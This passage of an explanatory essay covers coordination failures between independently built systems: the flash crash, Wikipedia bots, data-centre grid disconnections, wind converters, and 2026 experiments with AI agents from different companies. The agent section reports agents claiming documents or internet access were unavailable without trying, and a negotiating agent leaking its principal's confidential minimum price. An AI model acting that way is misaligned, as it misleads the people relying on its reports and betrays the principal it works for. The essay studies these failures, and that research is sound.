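The figures for the final seconds come from the staff findings quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

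Trading volume links the programs in a feedback loop. The selling program used volume as a sign of demand and sold faster when it rose, which is sensible because high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. But when a few fast programs trade the same contracts back and forth, volume rises without any new buyers. Every 1,000 contracts traded this way raised the selling program's target by 90.

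Aldrich and colleagues checked this account against every recorded order in the E-mini market, millisecond by millisecond, and found that it fits. They also built a simulation in which a large sale under similar conditions causes a crash without any news. They are less sure what ended the crash, and call this part of their work preliminary. Reports of share trades had been arriving later and later since the crash began, and the recovery started just after the late reports began to be labelled as delayed. The label may have reassured traders, or the delays may have been only a symptom of heavy trading.

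#### The dispute over Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 US authorities identified another possible cause. They accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London and was his firm's only employee, of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to give a false impression of supply or demand. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes his method. A program placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved. As a result, only 90 of 19,888 such orders over several years traded even in part.

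On the day of the crash, these orders were worth roughly $170 million to $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all displayed sell orders, according to Hedgeweek. Sarao's program cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., a minute or two before the steepest fall began. The regulators' 2010 account does not count against the accusation, because investigators had not looked for spoofing. James Moser, then the CFTC's acting chief economist, said they had the entire order book but were not thinking about spoofing, as Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) reports.

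There is some evidence that Sarao's orders mattered. Many trading programs look for imbalances between buy and sell orders, and the court found that prices dropped by a little over one price step on average while his program was running. Sarao admitted everything in the complaint, but in a settlement that forbade him to deny it publicly, so his admission is weak evidence of what caused the crash. And the CFTC (2015) alleged only that he contributed to an imbalance that contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

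Aldrich and colleagues measured how prices responded to order imbalances as far from the best price as Sarao's orders were, and found little or no effect. They conclude that his orders were probably not necessary for the crash and that he could not have foreseen it, though they concede that nobody can rule out that some programs reacted to them. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* adds that Sarao did the same thing thousands of times without a crash. This is a good argument that he was not the sole cause, but a weaker one that he did not contribute, since the same orders may have more effect when traders are nervous.

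The large sale and the reactions to it probably explain most of the crash, and Sarao's part was probably small. No one can settle whether the crash was an interaction failure in the strict sense. Sarao meant to move prices, so to the extent that his orders mattered, manipulation helped cause the crash. And as Aldrich and colleagues note, analysts do not have the specifications of the trading programs running that day, so they can't check whether each program met its specification.

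### Mutual waiting

Programmers speak of a deadlock when two processes each wait for the other and neither can continue. The airlock with two doors can be redesigned, with the best intentions, to produce one. Suppose there is no shared lock, and each door's controller follows these rules:

1. When someone presses the button, ask the other controller for permission, and open only when it arrives.
2. If the other controller asks for permission, give it, unless this door is open or is itself waiting for permission. In that case, reply later, once this door has opened and shut again.

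The two doors are now never open at the same time. But if two people press their buttons at about the same moment, each controller is already waiting for a reply when the other's request arrives. Both delay their replies, so both doors stay shut permanently, even though each controller is working as designed.

The original airlock broke an "always" rule, whereas this one breaks an "eventually" rule, that someone who presses the button will get through. This counts as an interaction failure only if somebody has set a deadline, such as "nobody is ever shut in for more than two minutes", because a deadline can be missed at a definite instant. The deadline is clearly part of safety for a person stuck between the doors during a fire, but a vendor thinking only about contamination could easily leave it out.

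A tie-break would solve the problem by making one controller give permission even while it is waiting and the other withhold it. If both withhold permission, they keep waiting, and if both give it, both doors open. Vendors working separately cannot ensure that their choices differ, even if each choice is sensible, so an integrator has to assign the roles.

A time limit alone may not prevent repeated collisions. If both controllers withdraw their requests after five seconds and ask again at once, they will collide every five seconds. Random delays work much better. If each controller waits a random whole number of seconds from 1 to 10 before asking again, the chance of another collision is 1 in 10, and the chance of three in a row is 1 in 1,000 (assuming that messages arrive well within a second). The odds are the same if only one controller picks at random and the other always waits five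 seconds, so one vendor can fix this version of the problem alone.

It is hard to say how often products from different vendors get stuck like this in practice. Accident records are a poor source, since two cars that keep giving way to each other don't crash.

### Opposed corrections: Wikipedia's bots

Suppose a heater from one vendor switches on whenever a room is below 22 degrees, and an air conditioner from another switches on whenever it is above 20. At 21 degrees both run, each undoing the other's work, and no temperature switches both off. Unlike the booksellers' prices, the room's temperature doesn't keep climbing, so a conflict like this can last a long time before anyone notices, and the first sign may be the electricity bill.

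This seemed to happen on a large scale on Wikipedia, where volunteers run programs called bots to fix links, remove vandalism and do other routine editing. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. A revert undoes someone else's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. Over those ten years, each bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each human reverted other humans 3 times on average. The researchers concluded that bots designed to help could keep undoing each other's edits, sometimes for years.

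Tsvetkova and colleagues note that the higher count of reverts among bots does not mean that bots fight more, because bots edit far more than people do and a smaller share of bots' edits are reverts.

Within the year, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, asking whether these reverts were fights at all. They collected reverts between bots in seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and found 561,936 in articles alone. In 93.9% of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted back on that page. The median delay before a revert was 62 days, which would be slow for a fight. They then sorted the reverts by the short notes that bots leave with their edits, and checked samples by hand. The results for articles in English Wikipedia were as follows.

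| Kind of revert between bots | Share |
|---|---|
| Updating links between language editions | 49.4% |
| Fixing double redirects | 45.2% |
| Other routine work, such as categories and page notices | 2.6% |
| Identified bot fights | 1.4% |
| Unexplained, but with "revert" in the note | 0.4% |
| Not classified | 1.1% |

A double redirect arises when an old page title forwards readers to a second title, which forwards them to a third. Geiger and Halfaker trace one example. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around the dash. Within five hours a bot called Xqbot had pointed an old title straight at the new name. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the old title back to its earlier target. By the usual definition DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot, but the two bots were running the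 same code for the same purpose, and any disagreement was between the people who renamed the article.

The most striking example is Addbot, which reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in twenty days in March 2013. For years, bots had maintained lists of links to other language editions inside the text of each article. Wikipedia then moved the links to a central database, and Addbot deleted the old lists with the community's approval. By number of reverts, this was the largest bot fight ever recorded, although it was actually cleanup. Addbot ran after the period that Tsvetkova and colleagues covered, so it did not inflate their figures, but their method would have counted it as conflict.

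Some of the fights were real, including one between Mathbot and FrescoBot. Mathbot kept lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a long form that gave the article's name twice. FrescoBot, whose task was to shorten such links wherever it found them, did so every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, for 41 reverts, until somebody raised the problem and Mathbot's developer changed the code. The damage was trivial, and the developers had no real disagreement about how the links should look. Each bot did what its developer had intended, and we can be more confident of that in this case than in any other here.

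### What a count of reverts leaves out

The replication is convincing on its main point, though it covers fewer languages than the original and six more years. About 41% of the reverts between bots in English articles happened in 2013, the year of the clean-up. But even if every identified fight took place in some other year, fights would make up only about 2.3% of the remaining reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues had already found that most of the reverts in their own period came from bots that maintained links between languages. Geiger and Halfaker have both worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, which taught them how to read its records but may also have inclined them towards a kinder view of its bots.

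They needed that knowledge because they found no general way to separate conflict from cooperation using only the data recorded with each edit. Real conflicts tend to be quick and to go back and forth, so speed and repetition are useful clues. But one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes it when the lock expires. On a page that administrators often lock, this looks like a long conflict, although the bots are doing two parts of the same job.

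The notes that bots leave can mislead too. In July 2016 a bot called CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, CyberBot II repeated it, and the two reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. Throughout, CyberBot II's notes described its edits as rescuing sources. One bot was faulty and the other was cleaning up after it, though the log looks like a dispute between them. By the three-part test this was an ordinary failure of a single machine, unlike the Mathbot case, even though the edit histories of both contain a page with 41 reverts.

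To tell such cases apart, Geiger and Halfaker had to find out what each bot was for. They read developers' requests for approval, discussion pages and Wikipedia's rules from the time, all of which are public. Companies that sell robots or trading programs generally don't publish such records, so an investigator with a complete joint log of their machines' actions might still be unable to tell a failure from routine work.

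## What does the electric grid show?

An electric grid connects machines from many companies, and its operators record voltage and demand every second. Those records show that in July 2024 and July 2026, dozens of data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously, each time after a single power line failed. Most of the machines involved were protecting something, and nearly all worked as designed.

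### Faults, voltage and backup power

PJM, the company that runs the largest US grid, quotes a definition of a fault as a short circuit, a broken wire or an intermittent connection. When a fault occurs on a transmission line, automatic switches called circuit breakers open at both ends, usually within a twentieth of a second. Many faults are brief, such as when a branch touches the line and then falls, so the breakers soon close again. If the fault is still there, they open again, and after a set number of attempts they stay open.

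Voltage is the pressure that drives current through equipment, and it differs from place to place. A short circuit sharply lowers the voltage nearby until the breakers open, and each failed attempt to reclose them lowers it again. Frequency is the number of cycles the current completes per second, normally 60 in the United States. It is practically the same across a grid because the large generators all turn in step. If a lot of demand suddenly disappears, the generators briefly produce more power than is used, so they speed up and the frequency rises.

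Data centres can't tolerate even short dips in voltage, so they use uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs). A UPS takes over the instant the voltage dips, usually with a battery that lasts long enough for a diesel generator to start. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the main types. It is a study of the 2024 event by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids. Some data centres have central units of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW), and others have thousands of small ones in the computer racks. Both kinds normally return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. A third kind uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, and a person typically has to switch it back.

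### 10 July 2024: the third dip

At about 7 p.m. a lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The damage was permanent, but the breakers at each end still made their three programmed attempts to reclose. This caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each down to between 25 and 40% of normal.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length in milliseconds | Cause |
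|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reclose |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | End A tries again |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | End B tries again |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | End A makes its last attempt |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | End B makes its last attempt |

About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all from data centres. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, a set of NERC slides, counts some 60 load points on 25 to 30 substations, which lost between 2 and 85 MW each. The utility's equipment disconnected none of them. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage.

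At first NERC's analysts could not see why the load had stayed away. Backup systems should have returned it to the grid within moments of each dip, but around 1,260 MW left at the third dip and stayed off for hours. The data centres' owners supplied the explanation, which was a control scheme that many of them used:

1. When the voltage dips, let the UPS take over, and add one to a count.
2. When the voltage recovers, return to grid power.
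3. If the count reaches three within one minute, move the whole site to backup power and keep it there until a person reconnects it.

The typical setting was three dips in a minute, though some differed. Switching to diesel after repeated dips makes sense for a single building, since the dips suggest that the grid is in trouble and running on diesel costs less than a computer failure. Reclosing makes sense for a line, since it often restores power within a second. But reclosing can also cause the repeated dips that trigger the switch to diesel. A broken arrester caused one of the six dips, and reclosing caused the other five. NERC attributes most of the loss to this interaction.

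The mismatch was narrow. The second round of attempts began about 16 seconds after the first dip, while the third round began 60.4 seconds after the second. If the second round had waited as long as the third did, no one-minute period would have contained three dips, and a site with the typical setting would have stayed on the grid. However, after a temporary fault, the line would have returned to service up to 45 seconds later. Raising the number of dips the site tolerated before disconnecting would also have worked. Either company could have made the change, but only if it knew the other's settings.

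### 22 July 2026: two waves

Two years later a wire pulled free from its sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account of what followed and preliminary findings from Dominion Energy, the utility that operates the line. The table below lists the main events and the immediate cause of each.

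| Time | Event | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | Breakers open, reclose and open again | The fault |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Each end tries again and reopens | The fault |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres using 2,970 MW leave | Voltage dips from the fault and the reclosing |
| Next minute | Voltage rises | The missing demand |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Each end makes its last attempt and stays open | The fault |
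| 07:57:40 | Data centres using 1,099 MW leave | The raised voltage, by Dominion's account |
| 07:57:40 to 07:59:55 | Capacitor banks switch off, and reactors, which lower voltage, switch on | The raised voltage |

The fault, which the breakers had multiplied, triggered the first wave of disconnections, and the second wave came from machines reacting to the first. When nearly 3,000 MW stopped flowing, voltage rose across the area because lines lose less voltage when they carry less current and the capacitors were still raising the voltage. The remaining data centres' equipment guards against high voltage as well as low, so some of them disconnected too, which could only push the voltage higher. Automatic safeguards and the operators then reversed the rise.

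Ting Labs, a company with 1.4 million sensors on ordinary electrical circuits, recorded the same order of events, with deep voltage sags around Northern Virginia and Maryland followed by voltage rises over a wider area after the demand had gone. But the cause of the second loss is somewhat less clear than PJM's summary suggests. The last two reclosing attempts came 15 and 10 seconds before it, so fresh dips may also have pushed some sites over their limits. Only the data centres' own logs could separate the two causes, and the findings are still preliminary.

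The timetable also suggests that counting schemes were involved in the first wave. The attempts came 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the fault, which matches 2024 almost to the second. Dominion puts the first big loss 24 seconds after the fault and 3 seconds after the fourth dip, which looks more like a response to repeated dips than to a single one, although Ting Labs describes the data centres as switching instantaneously. However, Dominion doesn't mention counting, and customers had their load back on the grid within 30 minutes, not hours. If counting was the cause, the episode is a little discouraging, because NERC had advised utilities 18 months earlier to consider data centres when setting up reclosing.

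In total, demand in Dominion's area fell by about 3,869 MW in a minute. (The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, possibly because the operators measured them at slightly different moments.) Frequency reached 60.092 Hz. Sensors from Washington to Chicago detected the voltage disturbance, McLaughlin (2026) reported for Reuters that day in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes. NERC's rules allow 30, though Henry notes in *Large Load Risk*, an article from the Texas reliability organisation, that recovery took longer than usual.

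Nobody lost power, but the second wave is somewhat concerning. It was 37% as large as the first, so this feedback loop was dying out, unlike the booksellers'. But there is no reason to expect the ratio to stay that low when more data centres are running or fewer capacitors can be switched off quickly.

### How often this happens

NERC calls these events customer-initiated load reductions. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC's 2026 report on the state of the grid counts two in 2025 in which data centres dropped more than 1,000 MW, and many more above 100 MW. NERC put one of the two, in February, at 1,800 MW, according to Utility Dive, while PJM puts what is presumably the same event at about 1,500 MW.

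Sudden drops in demand have also happened outside Virginia. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) lists four in Ireland, which grew from 74 MW in January 2022 to 387 MW in May 2025. Industrial plants can be involved too. Between 2020 and 2023, faults near one large plant on the Texas coast made demand drop by 400 to 700 MW on eight occasions.

### Were these interaction failures?

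Intent is the easiest of the test's three parts to settle here. Ting Labs says there is no public sign of malicious activity in 2026, and NERC traced the 2024 event to an ordinary equipment failure.

There is unusually good evidence that most of the equipment met its specifications. Dominion found that its protection cleared every fault in two or three cycles, or about a twentieth of a second at most, and that reclosing worked as designed. On the data centre side, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. The main exceptions are the arrester and the badly tightened bolts, which explain why a line failed. They don't explain why thousands of megawatts disconnected with it, because grids are supposed to survive the loss of a single line.

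Opinions differ on whether the data centres' settings were reasonable. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, called the sites too sensitive and said they "should not disconnect from the grid" for a fault that the utility clears normally. Savalia, writing in a personal capacity, replies in effect that the problem is two protection schemes that nobody coordinated. Savalia has the better case for 2024. The sites that left the grid at the third dip had already come through two others, one of them longer, so they were off for hours because of the number of dips. Bernabeu may be right about at least some of the sites in 2026, since the cause of each disconnection isn't public.

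The hardest condition to meet is the broken safety rule. Voltage and frequency stayed within the range that operators could manage, and in July 2026 no NERC standard applied to data centres, although NERC had issued an alert about them in May. The rule that Bernabeu had in mind, that a normally cleared fault should not cause the grid to lose gigawatts of demand, is sensible, but nobody had made it binding on the data centres in Virginia. "Near miss", the term in the title of the Uptime Institute's *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (2026), therefore seems right. The events had the structure of an interaction failure and would have become actual failures if the voltage had gone somewhat higher.

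They also support Perrow's warning that safety devices can add new ways for a system to fail. The breakers protected the line and the counters protected the computers, but together they strained the grid more than the broken part had.

### Whose equipment was it?

Neither NERC nor PJM names the companies that made or owned the data centres' equipment. NERC refers to owners in the plural, to "vendor-specific UPS controls" and to many variations in how sites responded. Its diagrams of UPS types come from Schneider Electric, which makes such equipment, but they don't show whose units the sites used. After a call with the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, Bauer also noted that the sites distributed power internally in more than one way. For 2026, the Uptime Institute refers to dozens of data centres, also without giving names.

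With so many sites and designs, the equipment probably came from more than one maker. Nobody outside the investigations can say how much of the lost load each vendor's products controlled, or whether one vendor's UPSs behaved better than another's. The 2024 mismatch was between the utility's breakers and the customers' backup systems, which is the only boundary that is certain.

### An oscillating wind farm connection

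The companies are easier to identify in some offshore wind cases. BorWin1 is a cable link that carries power from BARD Offshore 1, a 400 MW wind farm in the North Sea, to the German mainland. Alternating current is impractical over such a long undersea cable, so a converter on a platform changes it to direct current. The link shut down unexpectedly several times, most recently in February 2014, according to Offshore WIND's *TenneT Working to Power Up BorWin 1* (2014). That June, the grid operator TenneT was still looking for the exact cause with ABB, the link's contractor, and the wind farm's operator. TenneT's engineers later reported that converters could resonate with the small offshore grid in several ways and that the usual planning studies had not been sufficient (Buchhagen, Rauscher and colleagues, *BorWin1*, 2015).

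In an older grid, the physics of heavy spinning generators largely determines what happens in the first moments of a disturbance. The converters that replaced them have no such mass. Wachter, Gröll and Hagenmeyer explain in *Survey of real-world grid incidents* that a converter's control system generates its behaviour. At sea, the local grid may have no spinning generators, only the turbines' converters and the link's converter, each measuring and correcting what the other produces.

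Suppose that the voltage rises slightly.

1. The turbines' converters respond by changing the current they send.
2. The changed current shifts the voltage at the link's converter.
3. The link's converter corrects the voltage, but with a short delay.
4. The corrected voltage reaches the turbines, which respond again.

The oscillation grows if delayed corrections arrive just in time to reinforce the next swing and are strong enough to make it larger than the last. At 15 swings a second, a 10% increase per swing multiplies the oscillation by 1.1¹⁵, or about 4.2, every second.

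Amin and Molinas, in *Understanding the Origin of Oscillatory Phenomena*, reproduced an oscillation of roughly that frequency in a computer model of two wind farms and a direct-current link. They had tuned the link's two main control loops with comfortable margins by the standard measures. The system performed poorly without the loop that regulates voltage, but when they switched that loop on, the connected system began to oscillate at about 15 hertz.

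They traced the cause by calculating each side's impedance, which is the ratio of voltage to current at each frequency. Neither impedance is dangerous by itself, because the ratio between the two determines whether a disturbance grows or fades. An engineer who has only one converter's figures therefore cannot calculate which will happen. They fixed the problem with active damping, an addition to the link's control software that makes the link absorb the oscillation much as a resistor would. This reduced the link's impedance at low frequencies, and the oscillation disappeared. They also found that the system was stable when the link's control was faster than the turbines'. This safety condition depends on both products, so a vendor that speeds up its turbines' software could violate it without any change to the link.

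The model was not of BorWin1 and does not establish what caused the oscillations there. Buchhagen and colleagues describe high-frequency oscillations, whereas those in the model were slow, and Amin and Molinas themselves say that nobody fully understood the causes of the oscillations seen in the field.

It is also worth asking whether the vendors really were different. In Europe the turbines and the offshore converter usually come from different makers, according to Mugambi, Darii and colleagues (2024), in *Methodologies for offshore wind power plants stability analysis*. They also describe a case that leaves no doubt. At Johan Sverdrup, a Norwegian oil field, two direct-current links from different vendors supply power side by side, and engineers observed their converters disturbing each other. (Laboratory tests with replicas of both vendors' controls helped them to investigate.)

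### Is sameness or difference the hazard?

The wind farm case makes variety among vendors look dangerous, but Savalia draws nearly the opposite lesson from Virginia. The data centre industry copied reference designs from campus to campus as it grew, and in Savalia's words "correlated design produced correlated tripping". Owens makes a similar point about thousands of devices that each protect their own building and respond to one disturbance at the same moment.

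There is decent evidence that the designs are somewhat alike. The industry told NERC that its designs follow the ITIC curve, a shared guideline on how large a change in voltage computers should tolerate and for how long. Under the curve, computers should withstand a deep dip for only 20 milliseconds, and the shortest dip in 2024 lasted 42. Many sites also used much the same count. But Savalia does not compare sites with copied designs to sites without them, and NERC found considerable variety. The dips themselves may explain a good deal, because a dip to 40% of normal voltage triggers both a UPS designed to switch at 75% and one designed to switch at 85%.

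Variety would therefore help only if the sites differed in the right setting. If 60 sites used 25 MW each and all of them disconnected after three dips in two minutes, the six dips of 2024 would remove all 1,500 MW at once. If instead 20 sites disconnected after three dips, 20 after five and 20 after seven, the grid would lose 500 MW at the third dip and another 500 MW a minute later, and the last 500 MW would stay connected. Operators would find this smaller, staggered loss much easier to handle.

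Even then, different settings may not prevent machines from failing together. The data centres that disconnected in the second wave of 2026 had stayed connected through the first four voltage dips, either because their settings differed from the first group's or because the dips were milder at their locations. They then disconnected partly because the first group's disconnection had raised the voltage. Identical controls do not guarantee stability in offshore grids either. Mugambi and colleagues say that converters with different controls make an offshore grid's problems worse, but *Oscillations between Grid-Forming Converters in Weakly Connected Offshore WPPs* (2024) examines interactions between converters with identical controls as well as between different ones.

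The number of vendors probably matters less than whether anyone has chosen the settings with the whole system in mind. Power engineers have long done this with breakers. They set the breaker nearest a fault to open first and those further away to wait, so that one fault doesn't switch off a whole region. They make the delays different on purpose, much as an integrator would assign different tie-break rules to the two airlock doors. Two companies that choose their delays separately might end up with a useful difference, a harmful one or none at all.

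A repair doesn't always require new equipment. Owens reports that changing the settings of the Texas plant's motor drives and internal controls improved its ability to stay connected during a fault. Data centres may find it harder. Savalia expects that some can solve the problem by adjusting settings, but that others have UPS software that wasn't meant to be adjusted in this way, or need a redesign that takes years. Utilities would also have to publish the reclosing timetables of the lines that feed data centres, because an engineer who sets a counter to three dips in a minute can't otherwise know that the line will produce four in 21 seconds.

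## Do AI agents from different companies fail this way?

In tests, AI agents from different companies do fail together, often for the same reasons as airlock doors and space probes. It is much less clear whether mixing companies makes failure more likely, since many of the tests used agents from a single vendor. All the evidence dates from 2026 and comes from experiments rather than accidents. AI agents are easier to study than data centres because researchers can run the same situation hundreds of times and record every message.

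### The Salesforce experiments

The broadest of these studies is *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the software company Salesforce. The team analysed more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios in which agents needed each other's help but worked for different principals. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, such as the buyer or the seller in a negotiation.

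Each agent consisted of a language model and the software around it, called a harness. The agents used three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code with Anthropic models, OpenAI's Codex with OpenAI models, and Cursor with Grok 4.6. Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated computing environment with private documents, passwords and network access, so it could not open another agent's files. Agents could look up the other agents in a directory, send them messages and wait for replies. In most scenarios, one lead agent filed the finished work.

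The scenarios fall into eight families. The principals shared a goal in four of them: legal work (224 scenarios), customer relations (48), risk management (19) and a company whose team of agents keeps growing (83). Their interests partly diverged in software engineering (46) and security (10), and conflicted in commerce (32) and contract negotiation (26). Nearly half the scenarios are legal, so the results probably reflect the behavior of agents that write memos more than agents that trade.

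The researchers scored runs on three levels: what the logs showed each agent had done, whether the finished work was correct, and how each agent had behaved in its messages, given what its principal wanted. The logs matter because an agent may report a document as unavailable without having looked for it, and its message would read the same either way. Combined, the agents' logs form the kind of joint log that is missing for the West Hollywood crash.

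### Four kinds of failure

Shekkizhar and colleagues sorted what went wrong into 20 types in four groups.

Failures of discovery and delegation occur when an agent doesn't find or use a peer that could help. In one run, a lead agent built on Codex had to draft a fee letter for a financing deal. It had two of the documents it needed, and another agent in the directory had the commitment letter. The lead contacted none of the three available agents, wrote that the commitment letter was "not available for review", and filed its draft.

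In failures of grounding, an agent works from a wrong or outdated picture of what the others have, or the parties' records disagree. One lead agent had to write a memo about an expert's figures for market share:

1. The lead asked a financial analyst and a technical specialist for help. The specialist had the expert's report.
2. Before answering, the specialist sent its own question to the financial analyst.
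3. The financial analyst answered the lead but not the specialist.
4. The lead waited four times and then filed the memo without the specialist's answer.
5. The specialist stopped waiting and tried to send its assessment, but the lead could no longer receive it.

The two airlock doors that wait for each other's permission would stay shut forever, but here a time limit ended the wait too early. Such early filing became more common as teams grew, because a larger team leaves more requests open.

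A failure of verification occurs when an agent relies on a claim without checking it, or notices a contradiction and does nothing about it. In one scenario, a team had to find out who won the 2026 football World Cup, which none of the models could know from training. Only a Cursor agent could reach the internet. Its built-in browsing tool didn't work, so it reported that it had no usable access. It never tried an ordinary command-line request, which would have worked, and the team scored zero. A Codex agent with the same access tried one and found that Spain had beaten Argentina 1–0. When an agent wrongly reported that it had no access, the others tended to accept the report and stop trying.

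In failures of conduct, an agent acts against its principal's interest or breaks the rules of the transaction. In a negotiation over a commercial lease, the seller's agent had instructions not to reveal that the seller would accept as little as $350,000. After the two sides agreed on terms, the agent pasted its whole filing, including that figure, into a message to the buyer's agent.

Not all of these cases would pass the three-part test for an interaction failure. The seller's agent broke its own instructions, so the leak was a failure of one machine, even though two were involved. The market-share memo comes closer, since each agent did something sensible and nobody intended the result. But an agent's specification is usually about a page of plain English, so it is often impossible to say whether the agent met it. For example, a human lawyer would assume that an instruction to draft a fee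 letter includes asking around for missing documents, but nobody had written that down.

### Wording, checking and scores

Whether agents contacted each other depended mostly on how the researchers worded the task. The lead agent usually wrote to the colleague who had the missing documents if the assignment identified that colleague, but otherwise it often wrote to nobody, although the directory was always available. In 46 runs, a lead built on Codex sent no messages and never mentioned the listed agents. A company could easily miss this failure when testing a product if its test names the right colleague, because the agent then doesn't have to work out whom to contact.

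Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source, though some agents repeated calculations. They conclude that a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the procedure forces a check. One procedure required an agent built on Claude to compare certain numbers before approving a file from a Codex agent. The comparison failed in the first round, with a difference of 13.77. Later rounds showed no difference, and the agent approved the release.

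The study's design partly explains the finding about checking. The containers prevented agents from opening each other's files, so often the only way to check was to request the document itself or ask someone else. The AI system that first reviewed the logs may also have missed a few exceptions, though people verified the most important results.

Many of these failures occurred in runs with good overall scores. The market-share memo scored 0.95 out of 1 even though the agent holding the expert's report never managed to deliver its answer. A zoning memo scored 0.91 although its author never contacted the only other agent, which had the text of the ordinance. The lease negotiation scored 1. In the legal scenarios, the score is the share of checklist items that the final document satisfies, and a capable lead agent can satisfy many of them alone. Changing the lead agent therefore affected the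 scores, while changing the specialists made little consistent difference.

Similarly, in 73 of 175 valid agreements from contract negotiations, the two sides filed matching contracts but missed terms that would have increased their joint gain. This is a loss rather than a safety failure, but a check that only compares the two contracts would not detect it.

### Did single runs mix vendors?

Some agents from different companies did fail this way. The team in the World Cup scenario and a simulated vehicle market both combined agents built on Codex, Claude and Cursor, and the file approval involved Claude and Codex. But in many of the published examples, the agents share a vendor. The team behind the market-share memo ran entirely on Cursor, and both sides of the lease negotiation ran on Codex.

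Shekkizhar and colleagues ran each company's models in the harness that suited them best, so they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. They make claims about which failures occur, but not about how often. To find out whether a mixed team fails more often than a uniform one, somebody would have to run the same scenarios with both and compare the rates. The study does establish that separate files and separate principals are enough to produce these failures, even when the agents come from the same vendor.

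### A game with a cat, a dog and a light

The best evidence on the effect of mixing models from different companies comes from a much smaller test. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), such models played a simple game together without any chance to agree on a plan. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. The other, Bob, has to guess which it is, and the two share the score.

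- Alice can switch a light on or leave it off for free. If Bob then guesses correctly they score 10, and if he guesses wrongly they lose 10.
- Alice can remove the wall at a cost of 5. Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, which leaves them with 5.
- Alice can end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for half a point.

The light is useful only if both players interpret it the same way. If the chance of that is p, signalling with the light scores 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, or 20p − 10. That is more than the safe 5 only if p is above 75%. With no agreement in advance, p is about 50%, so the expected score is zero and Alice should give up points to remove the wall.

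Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean a cat, so it did well when it played against itself. But when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob, it took the light to mean a dog. Each model described its own reading as the usual or natural one, though Gemini had noted just before choosing that there was no real reason to prefer either. Scores between different models were well below the safe 5.

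This failure resembles the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, where two programs used different units for the same data, except that the orbiter had an interface specification that set the units. Here the two players interpret the same signal differently, and nobody has agreed on which interpretation to use. Both are reasonable, and neither model could find the fault by playing with copies of itself, because the copies would share its interpretation.

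Using a single vendor does not solve the problem. GPT-5.2 originally removed the wall in about 75% of games. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5%. In the rest, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gives Bob no information. The models behaved as if any copy would share an obvious convention, but most of them had no stable convention. Small changes in wording, such as calling the signals "red" and "blue" or translating the game into German, also altered their choices.

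Newer models aren't reliably better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. It helped to give all the agents the same short text of general principles for coordinating with strangers. They then chose the safe option consistently and scored 5. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from a toy game, with only ten rounds for each pair of models. In most real jobs the agents could ask each other what the light means, though the Salesforce runs suggest they might not.

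The choice of partners can matter in larger groups too. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) mixed two companies' models in a game in which a group risks a shared loss. The number of seats each model had made no difference to the result when Claude Haiku 4.5 played with Grok 4.20, but changed it greatly when Claude Haiku 4.5 played with Qwen3-235B. An integrator therefore can't assume that a result for one pair of vendors will hold for another pair, or even for the same pair in different numbers.

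### Payments that are each allowed

A failure can also occur when every agent interprets everything correctly. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a project of Microsoft and two universities, simulated a company that compensates unhappy customers. No customer may receive more than $40 in a quarter. Five agents, including support and billing, may each pay a customer once, and payments of up to $20 need no approval. In one run, the payments went as follows.

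| Payment | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
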